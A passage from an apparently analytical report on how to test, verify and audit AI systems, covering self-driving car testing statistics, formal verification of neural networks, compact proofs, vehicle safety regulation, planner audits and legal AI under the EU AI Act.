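Much more testing is needed when failures have to be very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is treated as a trial, a fleet must drive about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

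This is the cheapest version of the test. The required distance grows if cars have some failures or if the developer wants to show that they are better than human drivers:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
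| Failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is actually 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

All rows use 95% confidence. In the last row, a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing.

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can also fail the zero-death test. If it causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, it has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet with one-tenth the human death rate fails about a quarter of the time.

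Accepting less confidence reduces the number of miles a test needs. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, about 64 million miles would be enough, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass half the time.

### When software or conditions change

The bound applies only to the software version that drove the miles. If a developer updates its cars every month, 100 cars running nonstop cover about 1.8 million miles per version. A month without a death then shows only that the rate is below about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 150 times the human rate. If the developer has good engineering reasons to think that an update changed nothing important, it could count the older miles too, but the guarantee would then depend on the engineering argument as well as the statistics.

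The test also bounds the death rate only for the conditions it covers. Suppose the fleet completes its 275 million miles without a death but never drives in snow, which makes up 5% of its intended use. If the true rates are 1 death per 100 million miles in ordinary weather and 50 in snow, the cars will cause about 3.5 deaths per 100 million miles in use, more than three times the human rate.

During most road tests, a trained safety driver can take over before a crash, so a test without a death doesn't show what the car would have done alone, and developers have to reconstruct that afterwards.

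Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulations, staged scenarios and pilot studies, although they expect some uncertainty to remain. A simulator can produce billions of miles quickly, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies to real roads only if the simulation includes the situations that cause real crashes, about as often as they occur.

### Why red-teaming gives no rate

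A red team's attacks aren't a random sample of intended use. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the failure rate in use could be far below 2%, because few users write such inputs. It could also be higher if ordinary users often trigger a fault that the team never thought of. For the same reason, a tester can't apply the 3/N formula to 1,000 unsuccessful attacks.

A successful attack still proves that a failure exists, and a developer can roughly estimate the resulting failure rate by measuring how often the trigger occurs in use. If a phrase appears in one request in 10,000 and causes a failure half the time, it alone causes one failure per 20,000 requests.

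### How a verifier proves a property

In formal verification, a program called a verifier or solver tries to prove that no successful attack exists within a stated set of inputs. The user supplies a network with fixed weights, an input region and a property that the outputs should have throughout that region. The verifier returns a proof that the property holds, a counterexample (an input in the region whose output violates the property), or no answer if time runs out.

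Suppose a tiny network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and computes

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

The user wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Each of the two terms can be as large as 0.5, so adding their maximums gives a limit of 1, which is too high. But the terms can't both be large for the same x, so the verifier splits the region at x = 0.5. The first term is zero in the lower half and the second is zero in the upper half, so y is at most 0.5 in both. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on each one.

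Neural networks commonly use the ReLU function, max(0, ·), which either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Verifying a network with 300 ReLU neurons could therefore require considering up to 2^300 combinations of these two cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as what limits formal verification.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that handles the network's weighted sums first and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that this often lets the solver ignore many neurons altogether.

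Reluplex was tested on 45 neural networks for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and uses five numbers describing the state of the aircraft to recommend one of five turning advisories. A property to be proved might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, but some proofs took days and others never finished.

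### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds on each layer with the kind of splitting used above.

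| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice for a range of aircraft states | 139 proved and 47 violated, of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for everything in a box around a sentence's variations | 433 proved and 647 violated, of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 125 proved, of 200 |
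| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 100 proved and 29 violated, of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 | 17 proved and 1 violated, of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest of these networks, but some of its problems change only one pixel value. The vision transformers are tiny, with only two or three layers after the researchers reduced them, yet 75 of their problems remained unsolved after 100 seconds each. SaulLM, the legal model with 7 billion parameters, is about 100,000 times larger than these transformers.

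Progress since then is hard to judge. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists more than a dozen vision-transformer problems for which only one tool returned an answer, reporting a proof after about a second. These results may be a large advance, but no other tool confirmed them.

Such confirmation matters because verifiers can have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 false properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools wrongly reported 12 and 18 of the properties as proved. Kaulen and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that a separate program can check.

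Another entrant, SobolBox, searches for counterexamples and may declare a property true if it finds none. On the 1,080 sentence problems, it found 215 violations, while the winner found 647. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences, they penalised SobolBox for 403 incorrect results, most of them properties it had declared true. Treating a red-team exercise that finds no failures as proof of safety is the same mistake.

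Correct proofs can also cover very little. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, so they would be unreliable even if every answer were stable. Each proof covers only one image and its close variations. If a tester draws 100 images at random and proves stability for all of them, the zero-failure bound again puts the share of images without that stability at no more than about 3%.

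### Writing "brake for pedestrians" as a property

The ACAS Xu inputs have clear meanings, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation with a few inequalities. A camera image is a long list of pixel values. To verify that a car brakes for pedestrians, the engineer would have to define which of those lists show a pedestrian in the car's path. Developers train neural networks for this task because nobody knows how to write such a definition.

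A proof about small pixel changes to one photograph of a pedestrian covers camera noise, but not a different coat, a different posture or the same person one step further on. One competition benchmark allows for camera movement, but only over distances such as 0.01 millimetres, which a car at 30 miles per hour covers in less than a microsecond.

A more promising approach is to add a second network that generates images. In another benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. The network being tested estimates the distance from that image. The engineer can then write a property about a vehicle at a certain distance, and the verifier checks every image the generator produces for a small range of inputs. α,β-CROWN proved nine of these 21 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12.

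But the proof covers only images that this generator can produce. If the generator never produces an image of a person in a wheelchair, the proof doesn't cover that case. The engineer also has to define braking, including how soon and how hard the car must brake, and account for how the car's movement changes the next image.

Legal text has the same problem. For the sentence classifiers, researchers converted each sentence and several rewordings into points, each a list of numbers, and drew a box around those points. Some other points in the box correspond to no sentence, and some paraphrases may lie outside it. A rule such as "do not hold Andy responsible for Bob's acts" would be much harder to express this way, because it would have to cover every description of two people and what each did.

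### How a mechanism shortens a proof

Gross and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing an exactly defined task. Their transformers read four integers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. There are 64^4 (16,777,216) possible inputs, and every answer is either right or wrong. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

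The simplest proof is to run a model on every possible input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. If each input had five numbers instead of four, there would already be more than a billion inputs.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. Each model has one attention head, a component that weighs the numbers in the input and combines information from them. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The head then copies the numbers into the output according to these weights. For the input 50, 12, 7, 30, nearly all the weight goes to 50, and the model answers 50. The task is harder when the numbers are close. With one 20 and three 19s, the 20 gets only about 53% of the weight.

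The first shortcut works because the head produces a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 50, 12, 7, 30, it checks inputs such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30. If the model gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long the input is.

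The second shortcut relies more on the mechanism. A number's weight depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on its position or on the last number in the input. The proof can therefore group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the model receives the most harmful of them. It also assumes the worst-case effect from parts of the network that have little influence, such as a direct path from the last number to the output. With this shortcut, the computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of possible values.

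### How tight the bounds were

The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing the proof. The table shows four of them, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Group small numbers together | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Group small numbers, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2^21 |

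The first shortcut cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The second cuts the computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points, although it would save more computation if there were more possible values.

The choice of proof does not change a model's accuracy, but some proofs give lower guarantees because they count doubtful inputs as errors. Suppose one part of a model adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 63. The two contributions always cancel. But a proof that assumes the worst about each part separately sets y to 0 in the first and to 63 in the second, and concludes that the score could fall by 63. Handling the shared part of such sums together raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

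The quality of the explanation also affected the guarantee. Some proofs replace a model's attention weights with a single pattern based only on a number's size. The closer the actual weights were to that pattern, the higher the model's guaranteed accuracy tended to be, even though the proofs were equally long. An auditor could therefore use the guarantee to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs for this purpose, citing Gross and colleagues along with later papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

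Random testing would be more practical for measuring average accuracy alone. Testing 10,000 random inputs would estimate a typical model's accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is much more precise than a guarantee of at least 95.31%. The proof removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but it allows failures on roughly 5% of inputs, which could include those with a deliberately hidden trigger. Ruling out such a trigger would require a proof about every input that might contain it.

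Still, understanding the mechanism does support a guarantee here. The researchers use their explanation to decide which cases they can safely combine, and they use the proof to check the consequences against the actual weights.

### What blocks larger models

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves out small parts of a network that look like noise. In practice, the effects of these parts may largely cancel, but a proof has to allow for their worst possible combination unless someone can show why it doesn't occur.

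This problem appeared even in the one-layer models. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, and the researchers could approximate the product with a single pattern and a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. The effect could be much worse in a deep network. If the possible error grew by half at each layer, it would be about 11 million times larger after 40 layers. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

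Their models also lack MLP layers, which process each position separately and contain many of an ordinary language model's parameters. Even in these simple models, the researchers could not find a much shorter way to check the copying step, so they had to compute it in full.

Specifying the inputs and the correct outputs is another obstacle. Gross and colleagues assumed that every list of four numbers was equally likely, and their method also works for other distributions. But nobody can write down the exact distribution of the legal cases a court will receive, or a formula for the correct judgment in each.

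One suggestion in the paper is to replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of how errors typically combine. This could scale much better, but the result would no longer be a proof, because the estimate could be wrong for unusual inputs.

Interaction decomposition does not make proof easier, because it describes one case at a time and its short list of effects does not reduce the number of model runs needed. To shorten a proof as Gross and colleagues did, an auditor would need a mechanism that holds across many cases and a way to check it against the weights without running the model on each case.

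## Deciding on release in driving

Developers of self-driving cars can't prove that a network brakes for every pedestrian. Showing through testing alone that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. Developers therefore justify a release with several kinds of evidence. An audit of the network's logic could be part of that evidence, but the main safety standards don't require one.

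### The evidence behind a release

The developer starts by defining the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car may drive itself. These might be city streets with speed limits up to 40 mph, by day or night, but not in snow. Later safety claims apply only inside this domain, so the car has to detect when it is about to leave it.

Engineers then list scenarios that can occur there, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and vary details like walking speed and distance. They run most of the variations in simulation, stage some on a test track, and drive on public roads to find situations missing from the list. The track tests also show whether the simulator is realistic. If the simulated car stops in 22 metres and the real one needs 27, the simulated results make the car look safer than it is.

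The safety case combines this evidence into an argument that the car is acceptably safe in its domain. Four documents cover different parts of the work:

| Document | What it covers | Example of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | A memory error makes the brake controller ignore a command |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed but perform inadequately, and foreseeable misuse | The network doesn't recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box |
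| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The training data contain few pedestrians at night |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product as a whole | The developer claims that the car gives way to ambulances but has no evidence for it |

ISO 26262 suits handwritten software better than neural networks. It recommends measuring how much of the code the tests execute, but a single image can execute nearly all of a network's code, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. ISO 21448 is better suited to errors such as misjudging a pedestrian, which can happen without any malfunction in the car.

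None of the four requires a developer to explain the internal logic behind each decision or to use interaction decomposition. A developer could still use an internal audit as evidence in a safety case, but an assessor could reasonably ask how many faults the audit misses.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum held two votes because two international agreements govern vehicle rules. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that agreement and voted under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition, according to an AFP report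 in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The 1958 version was still a draft in early December 2026. Under a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it becomes a regulation unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. AFP counts 62 parties, so 13 objections would block it. An official of the working party that produced the draft told AFP he expected it to enter into force in January 2027.

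Countries in the 1998 agreement have to write the rules into national law themselves. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that a country can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

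The UN draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible and submit a safety case. After release, they must report serious events, and the cars must record safety data. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

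NHTSA's list of the draft's main provisions has no separate item for a network's internal logic. The detailed text may still affect how manufacturers document AI, and in December 2025 two industry groups proposed clarifying its wording on the subject. Since the rules rely on a safety case, a manufacturer could voluntarily submit an audit of the network's internal logic, and the approval authority would have to decide how much weight to give it.

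### Auditing one braking decision

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 mph when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 30 metres ahead. A car in the next lane is already braking for her. The self-driving car also brakes, and an auditor wants to know why its planner, the network that decides how it should move, made that decision.

The auditor first needs a score. Many planners output a path instead of an answer with a probability, so the auditor could use the planned deceleration as the score. If the planner chooses from a fixed set of paths, the auditor could also use the log-odds of it choosing one that stops before the crossing.

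A reasonable list of ten parts would be:

- the pedestrian, the crossing markings and the other car's brake lights;
- a parked van, an oncoming cyclist, the wet road and a poster showing a person;
- the car's own speed, its braking over the last second and its navigation command.

The list includes the poster because it should have no effect. The list should also include the car's own state, since the audit can't measure the effect of anything left off. The auditor also has to be able to vary each part separately. If the list included both the other car and its brake lights, some runs would have to show lit brake lights without a car.

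Masking a pedestrian is harder than masking a phrase. If a grey patch covers her, the planner may brake for the patch because it looks like an obstacle. Suppose that, with everything else masked, the planner brakes at 1 m/s² when she is visible and at 2 m/s² when the patch covers her. Her measured effect is then 1 − 2 = −1 m/s², as if seeing her were a reason not to brake.

Filling in the background behind her avoids this, but the auditor also has to remove her shadow and make matching changes to every camera, radar and laser scan so that the sensor data stay consistent. Moving her back onto the pavement gives a more natural scene, but this tests whether her position matters, and a careful planner might slow down for her there as well. A simulator makes all of these edits easier, as long as the planner responds to simulated images as it does to real ones.

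Other parts need different baselines. Setting the car's speed to zero would remove any reason to brake, so a slower but ordinary speed, such as 20 mph, makes a better baseline.

Now suppose that only the pedestrian and the other car's brake lights turn out to matter:

| Visible | Planned deceleration | Distance needed to stop from 30 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 m/s² | Doesn't stop |
| Pedestrian | 1 m/s² | 90 m |
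| Brake lights | 3 m/s² | 30 m |
| Both | 4 m/s² | 22 m |

The AND effects are 1 for the pedestrian and 3 for the brake lights. In the real scene, the planner's car stops 8 metres short of the pedestrian. If the other car weren't braking and the planner kept to its first plan, the planner's car would reach her at about 24 mph.

The reliable-effect ratio could easily hide this. Brake lights beside a crossing are a good reason to slow down, so experts may label them relevant, which would make the ratio 100%. If experts label only the pedestrian relevant, the ratio is 25%. The size of the pedestrian's effect is more informative than either ratio, because braking at 1 m/s² isn't enough to stop in time.

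### Successive frames

A planner usually uses several recent camera frames, since a single image doesn't show which way a pedestrian is walking. If the auditor masks her only in the latest frame, the earlier frames still show her, and the planner may continue to brake with good reason. Her effect on the decision would then look small, even though the planner relies on information about her.

Treating each object in each frame as a separate part is impractical, because ten objects in four frames make 40 parts and about a trillion masked inputs. Masking each object in all the frames at once reduces the masked inputs to 1,024, but the auditor then can't distinguish the effect of a pedestrian's presence from the effect of her movement. The auditor could measure the effect of movement separately by replacing her with a pedestrian who stands still in every frame.

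Some planners also carry a memory from one frame to the next. The auditor then has to replay the recording from the start for each masked version, because the memory would otherwise still contain the pedestrian. With two seconds of video at ten frames per second, one audit takes 20,480 network steps instead of 1,024.

An audit is also more useful at the frame in which braking should begin, because a car at 30 mph covers more than 13 metres in each second of delay. Half a second before impact, almost any planner would brake hard.

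### When the car changes the scene

Even a correct decision with good logic covers only one moment. Once the car brakes, its speed and position change, the pedestrian may react, and the planner makes its next decision in a scene it helped create. In a recording, those later scenes result from the human driver's actions, not the planner's.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of planners that learn to turn sensor data into driving, describes how errors grow. A planner trained to imitate people sees few examples of recovering from mistakes, so after a small error it may enter an unfamiliar situation, make a larger error there and eventually leave the road or crash.

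Suppose a planner has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. It makes 0.1 mistakes on average if it recovers immediately, but about 5 if one mistake makes all the remaining steps wrong. A tester who scores each step on a human driver's recording would rate both planners equally.

Imitation can also teach a planner the wrong cue. Suppose a recording has 100 frames and the human brakes in frames 41 to 70. A planner that repeats the driver's previous action gets 98 frames right and is wrong only when braking starts and stops. But when it drives alone from a moving start, it repeats its own previous action, so it never begins to brake.

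Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this problem causal confusion in 2019. In their example, the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. The light predicts the driver's action very well, but it is a result of braking, not a reason for it.

An interaction audit could detect this fault if the auditor includes the car's recent braking among the ten parts. The recent braking would have a large effect and the pedestrian almost none. If the auditor leaves recent braking out, the planner will brake even with all ten parts masked. The starting score will then be high, but the reliable-effect ratio does not include that score.

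To find out how the car behaves over time, testers need closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what it sees next. An auditor could decompose the outcome of a whole simulated drive, such as the smallest distance to the pedestrian, instead of one planned deceleration. For ten parts and a five-second drive, the auditor would have to simulate 1,024 drives and, at ten decisions per second, run the network for 51,200 steps.

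### Changing the instruction but not the scene

A planner can also give too little weight to an input it should use. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with a behavioural test that changed the navigation command while keeping the camera images and the car's recent movements the same.

Researchers tested 23 publicly available planners on 9,561 combinations of a scene and a new command. Each planner had to plan a path for the next four seconds under both the old and the new command. To succeed, it had to respond appropriately, stay on the permitted road and meet safety criteria such as avoiding collisions.

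| Situation | Correct response to the new command | Cases | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new route is reachable within 2 seconds | Take it | 334 | 10.0% |
| The new route becomes reachable in 4.5 to 8 seconds | Wait | 251 | 62.9% |
| No such route is available nearby | Don't follow it | 5,285 | 73.3% |
| The car has already committed to its route | Don't follow it | 580 | 35.0% |
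| The neighbouring lane is reachable | Change lanes | 2,716 | 0.45% |
| The car is already moving sideways | Finish the manoeuvre | 395 | 85.5% |

The planners were much better at continuing as before than at making a change. Even the best, OneVL, successfully took a reachable new route in only 22.5% of cases. When the decision was most urgent, the average for all planners fell to 3.2%.

A standard measure of driving quality did not reveal the problem. Eight planners scored above 85 out of 100 for quality on the same scenes with the original command, but none of them successfully took the new route in more than 1.8% of cases. Across all 23 planners, those with higher quality scores tended to do worse on the combined measure of route decisions (rank correlation −0.54).

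These eight planners probably infer the route from the scene and the car's movement and largely ignore the command. That would explain why one of them, DynVLA, never took a new route successfully but succeeded 64.5% of the time on average across the three situations where it should either wait or not follow the command. The success rates alone can't prove this, because a planner also fails if it responds to the command but cuts a corner.

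The opposite fault also occurs, where a planner responds to commands but can't determine when to follow them, so the response isn't useful. StateMLP, which plans from the car's own motion and the command without camera images, took the new route successfully in 15.6% of cases, more often than most of the planners that use cameras. But its success rate averaged only 8.7% when it should have waited or stayed on its route.

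An interaction audit might help explain the failures. If the command has almost no effect, alone or together with the road layout, the planner isn't using it. If the effect is clear but too small to change the path, the developer has a different problem to fix. But a decomposition takes 1,024 model runs and a paired test takes only two, so it makes sense to find the failures with paired tests and decompose only some of them.

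The results are limited because the planners are research models, which may differ greatly from those in commercial robotaxis. The test also stops after four seconds and uses fixed rules to decide which response is correct. But three reviewers checked a sample of 11,500 results and, after discussion, disagreed with about 0.7% of them, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain such low success rates.

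### Making planners easier to inspect

Developers can also train a planner to be easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) added a term to the training objective that rewards a network for responding to different, small regions of the image. An engineer can then see which regions contribute to steering or braking. They tested the network in the CARLA driving simulator and report that better interpretability went along with fewer traffic infractions.

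This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that inspecting the network made it safer. The new training term also discourages redundant features, which could improve driving even if nobody inspected the network. A better test would be to give engineers these maps for several planners and check whether they can predict which planners will commit infractions.

### The school bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 violations since the start of the school year, including some after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem.

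An interaction audit could have helped engineers understand such a failure. The parts it examined might include the bus, its flashing lights, the stop arm, any children nearby and how long the car had been waiting. If the lights and the stop arm had no effect, the engineers would check whether the car detected them. If they had a strong effect that the waiting time cancelled out, the car would have recognised the bus but moved off too early, which needs a different repair.

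The audit is less likely to have found the failure first. Someone would have had to choose a scene with a stopped school bus, and running the car through that scene could have revealed the violation. If the failure occurred only from certain angles, both the audit and the drive would have needed a scene with the right angle. If the stop arm was hidden from the cameras, it couldn't have appeared in any interaction.

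Violations after an update also show why a developer shouldn't test a repair only on the cases that prompted it. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a car fails to stop for at most one school bus in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. The developer would have to simulate most of these, with different streets, angles and weather. An audit of a few dozen could check whether the stop arm now affects the car's decision in each, but it couldn't replace the 3,000 tests.

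### What fleet data show

Fleet data measure crashes, the outcome that matters most to the public. In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared crash rates over the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same cities. They estimated the human rates from police reports and mileage data. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

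This is much stronger evidence of safe driving than a high reliable-effect ratio, because it counts injuries on real roads. But Waymo analysed its own cars, and police records miss some minor crashes, so the result for minor crashes depends on how researchers adjust for the missing records. The miles come from several software versions and from areas that Waymo chose to serve, so the percentages may not apply to a new version or a new city.

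The data provide little evidence about deaths. At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A driving system can also have a low crash rate while repeatedly doing something dangerous. Most cars that illegally pass a school bus don't hit a child, so the violations in Austin would barely change the injury statistics.

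Larger fleets will collect this evidence faster. The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, as The Korea Herald reports. If each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in less than eight months. However, these cars belong to several companies and run different software, so no single developer could claim all those miles. Each developer would also collect most of its miles after release, when passengers and pedestrians already bear the risk.

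## Deciding on release in law

Courts have no equivalent of the crash statistics for robotaxis. Nobody keeps an independent record of which judgments were wrong, and appeals reveal mistakes only in appealed cases. Even a reliable count of wrong outcomes would miss some defective judgments, because a judgment can reach the right result on a ground the law doesn't allow.

### Why the reasons count

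A car that brakes for another car's brake lights instead of the pedestrian still stops. The developer worries about why it braked mainly because it may fail to stop next time. A court, however, owes the parties its reasons as well as a correct result. Linna and Linna (2025) argue in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that the parties, appeal courts and the public must be able to scrutinize every step of a judicial decision.

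If a judge convicts a man of robbery on strong evidence but also counts his ethnicity against him, many legal systems would treat the judgment as defective, even if an unbiased judge would also have convicted him. They don't treat every bad reason this way, and an appeal court may uphold a correct result if the lower court's mistake didn't affect it. An auditor therefore has to separate prohibited grounds, which are a problem whatever the answer, from weak ones, which matter only if they can change an answer. The labels in the legal interaction audit don't make this distinction. "Forbidden" mostly marks phrases about the wrong defendant, and the victim's occupation was labelled merely "irrelevant".

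### Tools that only assist

The opposing view is that people should judge a legal tool by what it produces. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) cites Esposito's argument that decisions need explaining, rather than the internal processes of machines. Others can check a judge's written reasons against the law and the evidence without inspecting the judge's brain. Similarly, if a tool suggests a precedent and a lawyer reads the case and confirms that it supports the argument, it hardly matters how the model found it.

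This is convincing for anything a lawyer can check in a single document, such as a citation or a summary, but much less so for bias. A judge who receives a suggested sentence of 18 months can't see that the tool would have suggested 15 for a defendant with a different job, and both suggestions may be within the normal range.

The lawyer's check also has to work in practice. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) warn of automation bias, where people rely too much on an output because it looks formal. Suppose a tool makes a mistake in 5% of cases. If lawyers catch 80% of the mistakes, 1% of cases still contain one, but if they catch only 20%, 4% do. A developer who relies on human review should therefore plant mistakes in the tool's output and count how many the lawyers catch.

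Linna and Linna think current AI can be used well in law as an assistant for simple, repetitive cases and as a "sparring partner" for experts in complex ones. Lawyers probably check the AI's work least carefully in the repetitive cases, because the point of automating them is to spend less time on each.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies as high-risk those systems that judicial authorities, or others acting for them, use to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to particular facts, even if a judge makes the final decision. The category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, and tools that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. It also excludes a law firm's own research tool, even if that tool runs on the same model as a court's.

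| Duty | What the Act requires | What an internal audit could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The developer achieves a level of accuracy appropriate to the purpose and states it in the instructions | Little, because the audit doesn't measure how often answers are wrong |
| Transparency | The court can interpret the output and use it appropriately | A warning about facts that influence the output improperly |
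| Human oversight | The people in charge understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance and can override it | Examples of cases that need a closer look |
| Right to an explanation | A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the court to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Possible background on the system's output, but not the court's own reasons |

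None of these duties requires an audit of the model's internal logic. The developer of a court tool can also assess the tool's compliance without an outside body. An interaction audit could go into the technical documentation, which must describe the system's general logic and how the developer tested it.

The audit would be a poor answer to a defendant who asks for an explanation, because the defendant wants to know what part the tool played and why the court decided as it did. If the judge rejected the tool's suggestion, even a perfectly faithful list of interactions would explain only that suggestion, not the court's decision.

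These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to court tools, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect on courts before December 2027.

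### Tests of outcomes and of written reasons

To measure accuracy, a developer needs cases with known answers. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such cases by inserting errors into Chinese criminal judgments, such as a missing charge or a prison term outside the legal limits. Their benchmark has 8,700 annotated judgments. They asked 14 language models to detect whether a judgment contained an error, classify the error and correct it.

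The highest accuracy was 92.3% for detecting errors but 74.1% for correcting them. Two models built for law detected errors with accuracies of 48.1% and 26.3%, so labeling a model as built for law is no evidence that it is reliable.

People took the same test on 150 judgments. For detection, they scored 49.5 and the model Qwen3-Max scored 48.5. Both scores are probably close to the maximum. The detection score is the average of two results, one for faulty judgments and one for correct ones, so the maximum would be 50 if the sample contained only faulty judgments. That is likely, since Qwen3-Max scored 88.0 on the full test. The gap was larger for correction, where people scored 70.1 and the model 53.8.

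*AR-BENCH* examines outcomes and leaves out legal argument. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* examines both. GPT-5.4 predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of freedom of expression and wrote an assessment of each case. Three senior law students compared the assessments with the court's own reasoning. The results cover 22 cases and three prompts:

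| Prompt | Correct predictions | Quality of the reasoning, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No description of the legal test | 82% | 3.95 |
| An expert's step-by-step description | 77% | 4.45 |
| Steps that the model derived from the court's guide | 77% | 4.22 |
| Always answering "violation" | 77% | Not applicable |

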